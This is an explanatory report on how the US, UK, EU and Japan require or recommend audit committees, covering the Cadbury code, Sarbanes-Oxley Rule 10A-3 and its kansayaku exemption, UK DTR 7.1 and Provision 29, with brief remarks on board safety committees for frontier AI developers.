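# Mandatory audit committees and comply-or-explain codes: the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, and what they suggest for frontier AI developers

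## What an audit committee does and how a rule can require one

An audit committee is a small group of company directors, mostly or wholly independent of management, that oversees the company's accounts, internal controls and outside auditor. Listed companies in most of the world's large stock markets have an audit committee or an equivalent body. Governments have brought this about in two main ways. Some require the committee by law or as a condition of listing on a stock exchange. Others rely on a code of good practice that a company may depart from if it publicly explains why. The United States is usually cited as the example of the first approach and Britain of the second, though both countries mix the two, as do the European Union and Japan.

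The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen (2025) argue in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* that American state law should require AI startups to have a board safety committee of three independent directors, which would oversee safety audits much as an audit committee oversees financial ones. Few frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have anything close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave only OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver a score above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety.

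### Why managers should not choose their own auditor

The shareholders of a large company own it but do not run it. They elect a board of directors, which in Britain and America usually combines executives, who manage the business, with non-executive directors, who have no management job. Each year the directors send the shareholders a set of accounts, and an outside accounting firm, the auditor, checks whether those accounts give a true and fair view of the company's finances.

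Much of that check is a matter of judgement. Suppose a customer owes the company £50 million and has begun to miss payments. The finance director wants to count the whole debt as an asset, but the auditor doubts that the company will recover more than half of it. If the finance director also decides whether the audit firm keeps the job next year, how much it is paid and whether it wins consulting work, the auditor has a good commercial reason to accept the finance director's valuation.

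In May 1991 the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), a British body that promotes good financial reporting, joined the London Stock Exchange and the accountancy profession in setting up an inquiry into problems of this sort. Sir Adrian Cadbury chaired it. Scandals at the bank BCCI and in Robert Maxwell's companies kept the subject in the news during the inquiry. The Committee on the Financial Aspects of Corporate Governance (1992), or Cadbury Committee, traced the auditor's weakness to several causes. Accounting standards sometimes allowed more than one treatment of the same facts, and an auditor cannot hold out against a treatment that the standards permit. Shareholders formally appointed the auditor but had no effective say in the terms, and the committee saw no practicable way to give them a direct link to the auditor. The auditor had to work closely with the managers who had prepared the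 accounts. Audit firms also competed for business on price and on meeting the needs of the companies they audited, which were likely to have a clear idea of the figures they wanted to publish.

The committee chose to rely on non-executive directors after rejecting three blunter remedies. It thought a ban on selling other services to audit clients would limit companies' choice of advisers and could raise their costs, and that compulsory rotation of audit firms would throw away trust and experience. It also rejected a committee of shareholders, because nobody had explained how one could represent all the owners and keep in touch with them as they changed. An audit committee of non-executive directors gives the auditor direct access to board members who did not prepare the accounts. That access matters a great deal when an auditor suspects senior managers of fraud but lacks the evidence to confront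 them or go to the authorities, because the audit committee can order an investigation.

### The committee's work over one financial year

The model terms of reference that the Cadbury Committee attached to its report still give a fair picture of the job. Before the audit starts, the audit committee discusses its scope with the auditor and considers the fee. It reviews the half-year figures before they go to the board. Many companies also employ internal auditors, who test the company's controls throughout the year. The audit committee reviews their programme and makes sure they have enough resources and standing in the company to carry it out.

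The committee's heaviest work comes after the financial year ends. It reviews the draft accounts, looking in particular at changes in accounting policy, the largest judgements, significant adjustments resulting from the audit, and the assumption that the company can stay in business. The auditor and the finance director would each argue their case about the doubtful £50 million at this stage. The committee meets the auditor without executives present at least once a year. It also reads the auditor's "management letter", which comments on the company's control systems, and management's reply.

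Then the committee has to judge the auditor. The FRC's *Audit Committees and the External Audit*, a British standard from 2023, suggests looking for times when the auditor challenged management and examining what came of them. The committee recommends to the board whether to keep the firm, and the annual report describes how it reached its view. When the company puts the audit out to tender, the committee, not the executives, runs the process. It proposes two firms to the board, says which it prefers and why, and should consider a "price-blind" tender, in which it compares the bids without seeing the fees. If the board rejects the committee's recommendation, the annual report should set out both positions and the reasons for the difference.

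An audit committee does all this in only a few meetings a year. The Cadbury Committee thought it should normally meet at least twice a year, and British guidance from 2016, summarised in the accounting site IAS Plus's *Guidance on Audit Committees*, set the minimum at three. The members work part-time and lack the executives' inside knowledge, so they depend heavily on information from managers and auditors. They do not prepare the accounts or repeat the audit, and the whole board remains responsible for the financial statements.

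### Mandates, codes and the Cadbury argument

A mandate is a requirement in law or listing rules that a company cannot opt out of by giving an explanation. Under comply or explain, a company either follows a code's recommendation or publicly explains why it does not. A decision not to follow a recommendation is called a departure.

The Cadbury Committee made comply or explain famous. Its code is widely seen as the first of its kind, according to *Cadbury Report*, a page from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW). The code recommended an audit committee of at least three non-executive directors with written terms of reference, but no company had to have one. The London Stock Exchange required listed British companies only to report whether they complied with the code and to give reasons wherever they did not.

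The argument for this design assumed that companies differ. Smaller listed companies might have trouble with parts of the code at first, and the Committee wanted every board to apply it in the light of its own circumstances, putting substance ahead of form. The argument also assumed that shareholders can judge an explanation. Pension funds, insurers and other institutions owned most quoted shares by then, and the compliance statements would give them what the report calls a "ready-made agenda" for pressing boards to improve. A statute would impose a minimum standard, and boards would be more likely to follow its letter than its spirit.

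That last claim is weaker than the rest, and some of the evidence against it comes from the Cadbury report. The New York Stock Exchange had required audit committees since 1978. The report says American experience showed that even committees set up mainly to satisfy the exchange had "proved their worth", though it gives no measurements to support this. Still, if compulsory committees in New York became useful, it is hard to see why compulsory committees in London would not have.

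The British code also relied on compulsion more than the word "voluntary" suggests. The Committee warned that legislation would probably follow if companies did not back its recommendations. Marco Becht, a professor of corporate governance in Brussels, argues in the FRC's *Comply or Explain* (2012), a book of essays for the code's twentieth anniversary, that companies find it embarrassing to admit a departure, which pushes them towards conformity. If Becht is right, comply-or-explain reduces the variety that was half the reason for having it. The practical case for codes is stronger. Baroness Hogg, who then chaired the FRC, points out in the same book that British companies had audit committees long before the European Union legislated for them, and with a higher standard of independence than European law was able to require.

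### Degrees of legal force

Several kinds of rule lie between leaving audit committees voluntary and requiring them. Audit committees spread widely in Britain while they were still voluntary. By 1992, before the code existed, 53% of the 250 largest industrial firms had one.

Under a disclosure-only rule, a company must report what it does but need not justify it. For example, an American securities regulation quoted by Fan and Nguyen requires a company to "state whether or not" it has a standing audit committee, and a company without one could simply answer "no". The regulation does not require a company to have an audit committee, although Fan and Nguyen cite it as a precedent for compulsory committees. The requirement to have one comes from stock exchange listing rules under Section 301 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002.

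Comply or explain adds a duty to give reasons for not complying. Under the Cadbury code, a company with only two non-executive directors on its audit committee had to report that it fell short of the code's minimum of three and explain why.

Under "apply and explain", a company must follow a principle and explain how it has put it into practice. This is stricter than comply or explain because the company may not depart from the principle, but looser because the principle is broad. British listing rules now treat the principles of the current code this way and keep comply or explain for its more detailed provisions. The principles "allow for interpretation by companies", according to the FRC's *Review of Corporate Governance Reporting 2024* (2024). Apply and explain is easily confused with "apply *or* explain", a phrase from the Dutch code of 2003 and the South African code of 2009, under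 which companies may still depart from the code. According to Becht, that wording was an attempt to take the shame out of doing so.

A mandate with exemptions binds most companies but makes exceptions for specified others. The SEC's *Standards Relating to Listed Company Audit Committees*, a 2003 rule from the American securities regulator, directs exchanges to refuse to list any company that does not meet the audit committee requirements. Some European countries objected that their laws let shareholders, not a committee, choose the auditor. The trade publication PLANSPONSOR reported that the final rule therefore accepts other arrangements, as long as executives neither hire nor oversee the auditor.

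Audit committee mandates have exemptions, but a more basic duty can apply to every company. The British Companies Act 1985, which the Cadbury report reproduces in part, provided that "every company shall keep accounting records", and a company could not satisfy that duty by explaining why it kept none.

These degrees describe individual requirements, not whole countries. Even the original British scheme required companies to make the statement but not to have an audit committee.

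### Four questions about any explanation

How much a comply-or-explain rule achieves depends on who writes the standard, who reads the explanations, what happens when an explanation is bad, and what happens when one is false. A rule can be strong on some of these points and very weak on others, as the 1992 scheme shows.

The Cadbury Committee, not Parliament, wrote the British standard. Its members included the chairmen of the Stock Exchange and the Institute of Directors, senior accountants, and the chairman of the body that represented institutional investors, so companies and the readers of their accounts both helped write it.

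Shareholders were the readers of the compliance statement, with some help from the auditor. The auditor reviewed the statement before publication, but only on points that could be verified objectively, such as whether an audit committee existed, had three non-executive members and had written terms of reference. The board itself decided whether most of the non-executives were independent of management, and the auditor did not review that decision.

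An explanation can be true without justifying a company's departure from the code. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (2021), in *FRC Advice on Improving the Quality of 'Comply or Explain' Reporting*, reproduces one from a company whose chair did not meet the code's test of independence on appointment. The company said its non-executive directors had determined that the chair "continues to lead the Board effectively". This does not explain why a new, independent chair would have done worse. But the company has given a reason, and under the Cadbury scheme no official was responsible for judging whether it was good enough. Shareholders who found it inadequate could complain to the board, vote against directors or sell their shares.

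A company can also falsely claim to comply. In the sample of 100 companies behind the same advice, the FRC found many that claimed full compliance although they had departed from at least one provision. Some did not acknowledge that their chair had been on the board for longer than the nine years the code recommends. An outsider can check a chair's tenure from the dates, but needs some knowledge of the business to judge whether a reason for departing from the code is poor. Under the 1992 scheme, an auditor who found an undisclosed departure on one of the verifiable points was to point it out in the report on the accounts, and the Stock Exchange could publish a formal censure of a company that broke its listing obligations.

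## The United States: a mandate with exceptions for foreign companies

In July 2002, after a run of corporate failures, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Section 301 gave federal backing to audit committee standards that the stock exchanges had first adopted in the 1970s. An American company without a proper audit committee risks losing its listing, whereas a British company that misreported its compliance under the 1992 scheme risked public censure. Before an exchange removes a company's shares, it must give the company a chance to fix the defect.

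Section 301 applies to companies indirectly. Congress ordered the SEC to make a rule, and the resulting Rule 10A-3 of April 2003 requires the exchanges to set listing standards. The exchanges then apply those standards to the companies they list. An exchange may require more than the federal rule does, but not less.

### The five requirements

Every audit committee member must be a director of the company and pass two tests of independence. A member may not take any consulting, advisory or other fee from the company, apart from pay for sitting on the board and its committees. A member also may not be an affiliate, which broadly means someone who controls the company or is an executive of a business that does. The fee ban also covers money paid to a member's spouse, or to a law firm in which the member is a partner. Some companies wanted an exception for trivial sums, but the SEC refused because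 Congress had written "any" fee.

Both tests cover only present ties. The federal wording alone would let a finance director join the audit committee a month after retiring on a fixed pension. The SEC expected the exchanges to close that gap by also covering ties from a period before the appointment.

The other four requirements give the committee powers and money. It must be directly responsible for appointing, paying, retaining and overseeing the outside auditor, and for resolving disagreements between the auditor and management. It must set up a procedure for complaints about accounting, including a way for employees to raise concerns anonymously. It must have authority to hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay for the auditor, the advisers and the committee's running costs, in amounts the committee decides.

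If a company has no audit committee, its whole board counts as the committee, so every director has to be independent. The SEC said it would not grant case-by-case waivers.

The SEC allowed newly listed companies some time to comply. Before a company sells shares to the public, its board often consists of venture capital investors and insiders, and good independent directors may not want to join until they know the sale will go ahead. The SEC first proposed to let one committee member fall short of the independence tests for 90 days. Most commenters thought this was too strict, and the final rule requires one independent member at listing, a majority within 90 days and a fully independent committee within a year. An AI developer that listed its shares in the United States for the first time would have the same timetable.

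### Japan's case for the kansayaku board

Section 301 did not distinguish between American and foreign companies. Many of the foreign companies were foreign private issuers, a category with lighter duties under American securities law. According to *SEC Seeks Feedback on Foreign Private Issuer Definition and Accommodations*, a note by the law firm Katten, a company formed abroad qualifies if US residents hold no more than half of its voting shares. A company above that limit can still qualify if, among other conditions, Americans are a minority of its executives and directors.

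For some of these companies, the new rule conflicted with their home country's law. Large Japanese companies had to have a board of kansayaku, statutory auditors who monitor the directors and attend board meetings without a vote. These auditors could not serve as the audit committee required by Section 301, because its members had to be directors and Japanese law barred kansayaku from being directors. A separate audit committee would have duplicated much of the kansayaku's work.

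The SEC published its proposal in January 2003 and received more than 185 responses. According to an SEC staff paper, *Summary of Comments* (Minton, 2003), the treatment of foreign companies attracted the most commenters. Minton also lists three letters from Japan's financial regulator and one meeting with it between September and December 2002, before the proposal was published.

By January the SEC had accepted part of the Japanese case. Its proposal conditionally exempted companies with a board of auditors from the independence and auditor-oversight requirements. The dispute that followed was about the conditions and about a second structure that Japanese law would allow from April 2003. Under this "committee system", a company could replace its kansayaku with three board committees, including an audit committee with a majority of outside directors.

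The Financial Services Agency of Japan (2003) argued in its letter of 14 February that both structures were "substantially equivalent" to an American audit committee. Four days later Nippon Keidanren, the country's main business federation, made much the same case in its *Comments on the "Proposed Rule"* (2003). Both letters describe the kansayaku board's legal position. Shareholders elected kansayaku for four-year terms, compared with two years for directors. The directors nominated candidates, but the kansayaku board could veto them and insist on its own. No kansayaku could be an employee of the company. The shareholders or the company's articles set kansayaku pay separately from directors' pay, and the company had to cover a kansayaku's expenses unless it could prove them unnecessary.

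The kansayaku board also had powers over the external auditor. Directors needed its consent before they could ask shareholders to appoint, reappoint or dismiss an audit firm. The board could itself dismiss the firm for a breach of duty. An external auditor who discovered that directors had broken the law had to report it to the kansayaku. Japan's Financial Services Agency added that IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, defined an audit committee as any body that oversees the external auditor, "regardless of whether they have that title".

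This is a good case on appointment and tenure, but it is weaker on two points that mattered a great deal to Congress. The agency conceded that Japanese law did not explicitly let kansayaku resolve disagreements between management and the auditor or set the auditor's pay, and it relied instead on their general audit powers. The second weakness was membership, because until May 2005 only one kansayaku out of a minimum of three had to be an outsider, meaning someone who had not worked for the company or its subsidiaries in the previous five years. The other two could have been managers there a year earlier. Both letters also rely on statutes, and neither gives an example of kansayaku opposing a board.

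Nippon Keidanren defended insiders more openly. It wrote that Japanese companies could not readily find capable outsiders, that a full-time member from inside the company knew the business, and that Japanese experts doubted whether a committee of only part-time outsiders would work. This argument has some merit, since audit committee members everywhere depend on managers for information. But it is an argument against full independence, which Congress had already chosen, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that Japan offered an equivalent.

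### What Japan got

The Japanese letters asked for several changes. The SEC granted those that made the exemption easier to use and refused most of those that would have widened it.

The SEC had asked whether the exemption should have a "sunset date", after which it would reconsider the question. Both letters objected, and the final rule has no such date. The proposal had also limited the exemption to companies listed or quoted somewhere outside the United States. Japan's governance requirements came mainly from company law, not stock exchange rules, and the Financial Services Agency of Japan pointed out that two Japanese companies traded on Nasdaq but on no Japanese market. The condition would have forced them to leave Nasdaq, and the SEC dropped it. Nippon Keidanren had explained that most Japanese companies elect directors and kansayaku at a meeting in late June, which takes months to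 prepare. The SEC gave all foreign private issuers until 31 July 2005 to comply, at least nine months longer than most American companies.

The SEC would not extend the exemption to companies that chose the committee system. As a result, a company that kept its kansayaku was exempt, while one that moved to a structure much closer to the American design had to meet the American rule in full. The Financial Services Agency of Japan had warned that this would discourage companies from making the change, but the burden may have been lighter than it feared. The proposal guaranteed that a member with no more than 10% of the shares and no executive job would not count as an affiliate, but only if the member was also "not a director", which made little sense for a committee of directors. The SEC removed those words after Nippon Keidanren and other commenters objected. A former manager who sat full-time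 on a Japanese audit committee and was paid only for board work could then apparently pass both federal tests.

Nippon Keidanren also wanted the SEC to recognise equivalence "en masse for each country", which would have exempted every Japanese company. The SEC instead set conditions that each company had to meet to be exempt. Its release mentions Japan, Italy and Brazil only as examples.

Lawyers and regulators can use this technique, recognition of equivalents, wherever two countries pursue the same purpose through different institutions. The regulator decides which features of its own institution matter and accepts any foreign body that has them. The SEC accepted a board of auditors only if the law of the company's home country required or permitted one and the board was at least partly separate from the board of directors. Management could not elect its members, and no executive officer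 could sit on it. Home-country law also had to set some standard of independence, though the SEC did not say how strict. The board of auditors had to oversee the outside auditor, handle complaints, hire advisers and have funding, but only "to the extent permitted by law", so foreign law could limit these powers but could not waive the conditions that kept executives out.

Unlike a list of approved countries, the list of conditions does not need revising whenever a country changes its company law. It also meant that the SEC did not have to judge Japanese law as a whole. The drawback is that no official certifies in advance that a company meets the conditions. The company decides this itself and tells its investors.

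### Accommodations for other countries

Japan was one of several countries whose institutions did not fit the US rule. German law, for instance, puts employees on the supervisory board, the upper tier of a two-tier board, which oversees the managers on the lower tier. These employees fail the fee test because the company pays them a salary, but the SEC accepted that employees who are not executives can be an independent check on management. The table lists the main accommodations in the 2003 rule and whether a company that uses one must disclose this and assess the effect.

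| Arrangement | What the rule allows | Conditions | Disclosure and assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board of auditors, such as the kansayaku board | It stands in for the audit committee | Those described above | Yes |
| Two-tier board | The supervisory board counts as the board of directors | It forms an audit committee, or acts as one if all its members meet the independence rule or an exception to it | No |
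| Employee representative | Full membership of the committee | Not an executive officer; the seat comes from home-country rules, the company's own documents or a labour agreement | Yes |
| Representative of a controlling shareholder | A seat as an observer | No vote, not the chair, not an executive officer, no fees | Yes |
| Representative of a foreign government | Full membership of the committee | Not an executive officer, no fees | Yes |
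| Shareholders, a court or the state choose the auditor | The home-country procedure continues | The committee makes any recommendation to shareholders and has what other powers the law permits | No |

Executives cannot use any of the exceptions for committee members. The exceptions treat owners less consistently. A private controlling shareholder may send only an observer to the audit committee, but a controlling government may send any number of voting members. The SEC had proposed a limit of one government representative and removed the limit after commenters objected. Both kinds of owner could have the same reasons to want flattering accounts, and in its release the SEC justifies the difference only by the need to "address foreign practices".

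### Explanations inside the mandate

The last column of the table comes from paragraph (d) of Rule 10A-3. A company that relies on an exception marked "yes" must say so in its annual report and give its assessment of whether, and how, this would "materially adversely affect" the audit committee's ability to act independently and meet the rule's other requirements. The duty also applies to American companies, including newly listed ones whose committee members are not yet all independent. It also applies when a member loses independence through no fault of their own, for example because the company has bought a client of the member's law firm. That member may stay until the next annual meeting or for one year, whichever comes first.

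The duty does not apply to the two arrangements marked "no" because the SEC classed them as clarifications of the rule, not exemptions from it. A German company therefore need not explain its two-tier board, but it must disclose and assess the presence of an employee on its audit committee.

A British company that departs from the code has to say why. Paragraph (d) requires an American or foreign company that relies on an exception to say what harm its arrangement might do, which is in principle the harder question. Nippon Keidanren thought this assessment was pointless, because a company that qualified for the exception had already met independence standards at home and could only answer that there was no harm. Investor groups supported the assessment, and the SEC kept it. But the SEC also estimated that about 300 foreign companies a year would include the disclosure in their annual reports,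 and that the whole disclosure would take each company 15 minutes, which is enough time to write a standard sentence but not to think much about the committee. The statement that a company relies on an exception is probably more useful than the assessment, because an investor can follow it up.

Section 407 of the Act is closer to the British comply-or-explain approach. It requires a company to disclose whether its audit committee has at least one financial expert and, if not, to explain why, but it does not require the company to appoint one. The disclosure duty also applies to foreign companies that use the board-of-auditors exemption, so a Japanese company that uses it must report whether one of its kansayaku is an expert in the accounting principles used in its main accounts.

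A third duty applies to the independence standards that exchanges add to the two federal tests. In exceptional circumstances, an exchange may let a board appoint someone who fails the exchange's own standards, but not someone who fails the federal tests. The company must then describe the relationship that makes the director not independent and give the board's reasons for the appointment.

In all three cases shareholders, not the SEC, decide whether the explanation is convincing. They are in a somewhat stronger position than readers of a British compliance statement were in 1992, because the company files its explanation with a regulator and a false one can break federal securities law.

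### Do the exceptions hollow out the rule?

The SEC is reconsidering who should count as a foreign private issuer. Commissioner Mark Uyeda said in a June 2024 speech, quoted by Zepralka, Zaefen and Walsh (2026), that the definition should reflect "today's capital markets and corporate structures". A year later the SEC asked for comments in its *Concept Release on Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* (2025). A concept release comes before any formal proposal, and Freshfields' *SEC Revisits Foreign Private Issuer Eligibility* calls this one a preliminary step. The comment period closed in September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert. In June 2026 Zepralka and colleagues still described a new definition as a possibility, and the SEC's page, last updated on 31 July 2026, still presented the document as a concept release. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects a proposal in the near to medium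 term.

The SEC treats foreign private issuers more lightly on the assumption that a regulator at home supervises them and that their shares trade abroad. The best evidence against the exceptions comes from SEC studies reported by the National Law Review. They suggest that more than half of the foreign private issuers reporting in the United States now trade mostly or only on American markets. If these companies also receive little supervision at home, the SEC is relying on oversight that largely does not exist.

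This is a serious objection to the definition but a weaker one to Rule 10A-3, because being a foreign private issuer does not by itself excuse a company from having an independent audit committee. The company must also qualify for one of the rule's specific accommodations, and the broadest is available only where home-country law provides for a board of auditors. A company registered in a country with no such law, and traded only in New York, needs a fully independent committee, as an American company does.

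The reply that the exceptions made the rule workable is also strong where the rule directly conflicted with foreign law. A German company could not remove employees from its supervisory board to satisfy the SEC, and a Japanese company could not appoint its kansayaku as directors. Without exceptions, some of these companies would have left the American exchanges, and Americans who wanted their shares would have had to buy them abroad, where Section 301 would not apply.

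The reply is weaker where home-country law gives companies a choice. From April 2003 a Japanese company no longer had to have kansayaku. It could instead set up an audit committee of directors and make every member independent, so it could follow the American rule without breaking Japanese law. The exemption still covered companies that kept kansayaku, because the SEC accepted bodies that home-country law permits but does not require. This is a gap in the mandate, but a limited one, because a company that uses the exemption must still keep its executives off the board of auditors and disclose every year that it relies on the exemption.

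A narrower definition of foreign private issuer would affect companies like the two that traded only on Nasdaq in 2003, when Japan persuaded the SEC that a company did not need a listing at home to qualify for the exemption. If the SEC now excludes companies traded only in the United States from the definition, they will lose the exemption, and any that still have kansayaku will also need an American-style audit committee.

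## The United Kingdom: a code on top of a legal minimum

Audit committees were voluntary under the Cadbury scheme, but since 2008 the law has required most companies with shares or bonds on Britain's main markets to have a body that does an audit committee's work. Explaining why they don't have one is not enough. The comply-or-explain code now goes well beyond this legal minimum.

### What the law requires

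The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial markets, sets the legal minimum in its Disclosure Guidance and Transparency Rules. One chapter, *DTR 7.1 Audit committees*, requires a company to have "a body or bodies" responsible for a list of functions. The chair and a majority of the members must be independent. At least one member must be competent in accounting or auditing, and the members as a whole must know the company's industry.

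The body has to monitor how the company prepares its accounts, the controls over financial reporting, and the audit. It must check that the auditor is independent, especially if the audit firm also sells the company other services. It runs the selection of an auditor and recommends one. The company must publish which body does this work and how it is composed.

The rule, which implements an EU directive and stayed in force after Britain left the EU, is loose in other respects. It sets no minimum size for the committee and does not list the ties that would compromise a member's independence. As worded, it could even allow an executive to hold one of the seats not reserved for independent members. But banks and insurers are also subject to a separate rule from their supervisor, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), that allows only non-executive directors on the committee.

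The FCA's *Disclosure Guidance and Transparency Rules sourcebook* (2020) exempts investment funds, subsidiaries whose parent company already meets the requirements, and banks that have issued only small amounts of traded debt. It also exempts companies that exist only to issue asset-backed securities if they publish their reasons for thinking an audit committee inappropriate, which makes this part of the British mandate a comply-or-explain rule.

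Most companies have little reason to think about DTR 7.1. In the FCA's view, a company that follows the relevant parts of the UK Corporate Governance Code, the successor to the Cadbury code, already meets almost all of it. As the legal minimum, DTR 7.1 limits how far a company can depart from the Code.

### What the listing rules and the Code add

The FCA also writes the listing rules, which require a statement about the Code. A company in the main category for commercial companies must report how it has applied the Code's principles, in a way that lets shareholders evaluate what it did. It must also state whether it complied with all the relevant provisions throughout the year. If it did not, it must say which provisions it did not comply with, during what period and why.

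Foreign companies in the same category have the same duty. The FCA therefore did not need conditions like those the SEC wrote for boards of kansayaku. Under the Code, a Japanese company listed in London can keep its kansayaku and explain why.

Under Principle M of the FRC's *UK Corporate Governance Code 2024* (2024), the board should have formal and transparent procedures to ensure that internal and external audit are independent and effective. A company can choose its own procedures, but it cannot justify having none by giving an explanation. The audit committee itself is covered in the Code's provisions, which a company can depart from if it explains why.

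Under Provision 24, the board should set up an audit committee made up entirely of independent non-executive directors. The committee should have at least three members, or two if the company is outside the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies listed in London. The chair of the board should not be a member, and at least one member should have recent and relevant financial experience. Nine of the 100 companies in the FRC's *Annual Review of Corporate Governance Reporting* (2025) departed from this provision, mostly temporarily, after board changes.

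Provision 25 gives the committee a wider job than DTR 7.1 does. The committee should review the company's risk management and internal controls in general, unless the board or a separate risk committee does so. If the company has no internal auditors, the committee should consider each year whether it needs them. Under Provision 26, the annual report should describe the committee's work. A company without internal auditors should also explain why it has none and how it gets assurance by other means.

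A board that wants a director with ties to the company on its audit committee can sometimes comply with Provision 24 by deciding that the director is independent. Provision 10 lists circumstances likely to impair independence, such as employment by the company in the past five years, a material business relationship in the past three, or more than nine years on the board. If one applies, the board can still count the director as independent if it clearly explains why. The American rule gives boards no such discretion over a director who takes a consulting fee, but the British list, unlike the federal tests, covers former employees.

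### A minimum standard that is not compulsory

Provision 25 also says that the committee should follow the FRC's Minimum Standard on choosing and overseeing the auditor. Despite its name, the standard is not a legal minimum. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FRC publishes new minimum standard for FTSE 350 audit committees* (2023), it addresses problems that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) identified in a 2019 study of the audit market. In May 2022 the government announced that a new regulator would be able to impose minimum requirements on the audit committees of FTSE 350 companies.

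The FRC published the standard before that regulator existed, and said that it would become mandatory if Parliament passed the necessary law. IAS Plus' *FRC publishes minimum standard for audit committees* explained that the FRC had no power to enforce it until then, and FTSE 350 companies were to adopt it on a comply-or-explain basis. The 2024 Code extended it to smaller companies on the same terms. The FRC's guidance page *Audit Committees* says that companies "must follow" the standard "on a comply or explain basis", so a company may depart from it if it gives a reason.

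Most of the text came from older guidance, and the main addition concerns competition between audit firms. A committee should manage the company's consulting contracts so that enough firms remain independent and able to bid for the audit. If an eligible firm declines to bid, the committee should ask why and remind the firm that it may lose the chance to sell the company other services.

Beneath the standard is a compulsory law on audit tenders. It applies to public-interest entities, mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, which must put the audit out to tender every ten years and change audit firm every twenty. The Cadbury Committee had rejected compulsory rotation, so British law is now stricter on this point than the code's founders wanted. The Audit Regulation, an EU law that Britain kept and that DTR 7.1 requires committees to follow, also requires the committee to offer the board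 at least two candidates and give reasons for preferring one of them. It forbids tenders that exclude firms with a small market share.

The table compares the compulsory requirements with the recommendations that a company can decline to follow if it gives reasons.

| Matter | Cannot be explained away | Can be explained away |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | A body that performs the audit committee's functions | A board committee set up for the purpose |
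| Independence | A majority of members, and the chair | Every member |
| Size | No set number | Three members, or two in a smaller company |
| Expertise | One member competent in accounting or auditing; knowledge of the industry across the committee | One member with recent and relevant financial experience |
| Choice of auditor | The committee runs the selection and gives the board two candidates with a reasoned preference; the tender does not shut out smaller firms; a tender every ten years and a new firm every twenty | The committee considers a price-blind tender and asks firms that decline to bid for their reasons |
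| Controls | The committee monitors controls over financial reporting | The board declares whether all its material controls work |
| Reporting | Who does the work; whether the company complied with the Code and, if not, why | A description of the committee's work |

A company's audit committee might have an independent chair, a second independent director and a representative of the largest shareholder. The company has departed from Provision 24 and must explain why, but it is within the law because two of the three members are independent. If the second independent director resigns, only half the remaining members are independent, and the company is in breach of DTR 7.1 however good its explanation.

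### Provision 29: the declaration on controls

Provision 29, the last in the table's "controls" row, is new. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2026, so the first reports under it will appear in 2027. At least once a year, the board should review all the company's material controls, meaning the checks and procedures that matter most to the company. The annual report should describe the review and declare whether these controls were effective on the balance sheet date. If any were not, the report should describe them and what the board has done or proposes to do about them.

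The review covers operational and compliance controls as well as financial ones. For an AI developer, it might include restrictions on who can copy or release a model. Each board decides which of its controls are material. According to the FRC's *Provision 29 Mythbuster*, most companies seem to have identified between 30 and 50 material controls, but the FRC will not say whether a company has chosen the right ones and does not expect the annual report to list them.

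Assessing controls at a single date also limits what readers learn. Suppose a control over payments fails in June and the company fixes it in November. If the financial year ends on 31 December, the board can declare the control effective and need not mention the failure, unless it has already become public.

Burrows (2026), in *Corporate Law Update*, reports that lawyers largely see Provision 29 as Britain's answer to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The British declaration covers much more of the business than the American law, which applies only to controls over financial reporting. However, the American law also requires the auditor to report on those controls, as the ICAEW's *Revisions to Provision 29 of the UK Code* points out, while nobody outside the company has to check the British declaration.

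The FRC's *Mythbuster* (2026) states that the auditor instead reads the declaration and considers whether it is materially inconsistent with the accounts or with anything learned during the audit. If the auditor has found a significant weakness in the same area, that does not necessarily contradict a declaration that the controls are effective. If the auditor finds a material inconsistency and the board will not correct it, the auditor may describe it in the audit report, according to Ankura's *New Corporate Governance Code Controls Requirements*.

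Ankura, a consultancy, also identifies a reason for boards to be wary of admitting weaknesses in their controls. Since 2025 a large organisation has been criminally liable if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. A company whose board has reported an ineffective control will probably find that defence harder to make. Boards therefore have a legal incentive to declare their controls effective, and no outsider has to test the declaration. They can also decline to make it and explain why, because Provision 29, like the Code's other provisions, is comply-or-explain.

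### From Carillion to the abandoned Bill

The declaration on controls could have become law. In January 2018 the construction company Carillion collapsed, and several inquiries into British auditing followed. Sir John Kingman reviewed the regulation of auditors, the CMA studied the market for audits, and Sir Donald Brydon examined what an audit should cover. Hinks, in *Government reneges on audit reform*, also counts two parliamentary reviews and a government white paper.

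The resulting plan would have replaced the FRC with an Audit, Reporting and Governance Authority (ARGA). The new regulator would have been able to investigate company directors and punish them for serious failures. The planned legislation would also have extended the stricter audit rules for public-interest entities to large private companies.

Ministers and the FRC had cut the plan back well before it ended. The previous government dropped a proposed requirement for companies to report on their resilience, and the statement on internal controls moved from the planned law to the Code. In November 2023 the FRC also dropped more than half of its proposed changes to the Code. CMS's *Revised UK Corporate Governance Code and Guidance* says the FRC cited responses to its consultation and the government's wish to reduce red tape as reasons. The Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill still appeared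 in the government's legislative programme in 2024.

On 20 January 2026 the government abandoned the audit reform bill, saying it wanted to avoid "significant new costs for large firms". The Institute of Directors complained in *The Audit Reform and Corporate Governance Bill* that the news came in the thirteenth paragraph of a press release about red tape and growing businesses.

The responsible minister had given fuller reasons a day earlier in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (McDougall, 2026). He wrote that the reforms would be beneficial but some would raise costs for business, and that the government's priority was growth. He also wrote that reform had become less pressing because audits and their regulation had improved since Carillion, and that parliamentary time was short. The government still intended to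 give the FRC a proper basis in statute, but set no date.

Evidence supports McDougall on audit quality. *Audit reform after the shelved Bill* (2026), by the audit research centre CPIA, cites FRC results from 2025 in which five of the six largest audit firms did well on at least 90% of the audits assessed. Even the ICAEW (2026), which was disappointed by the decision, said audit quality had vastly improved.

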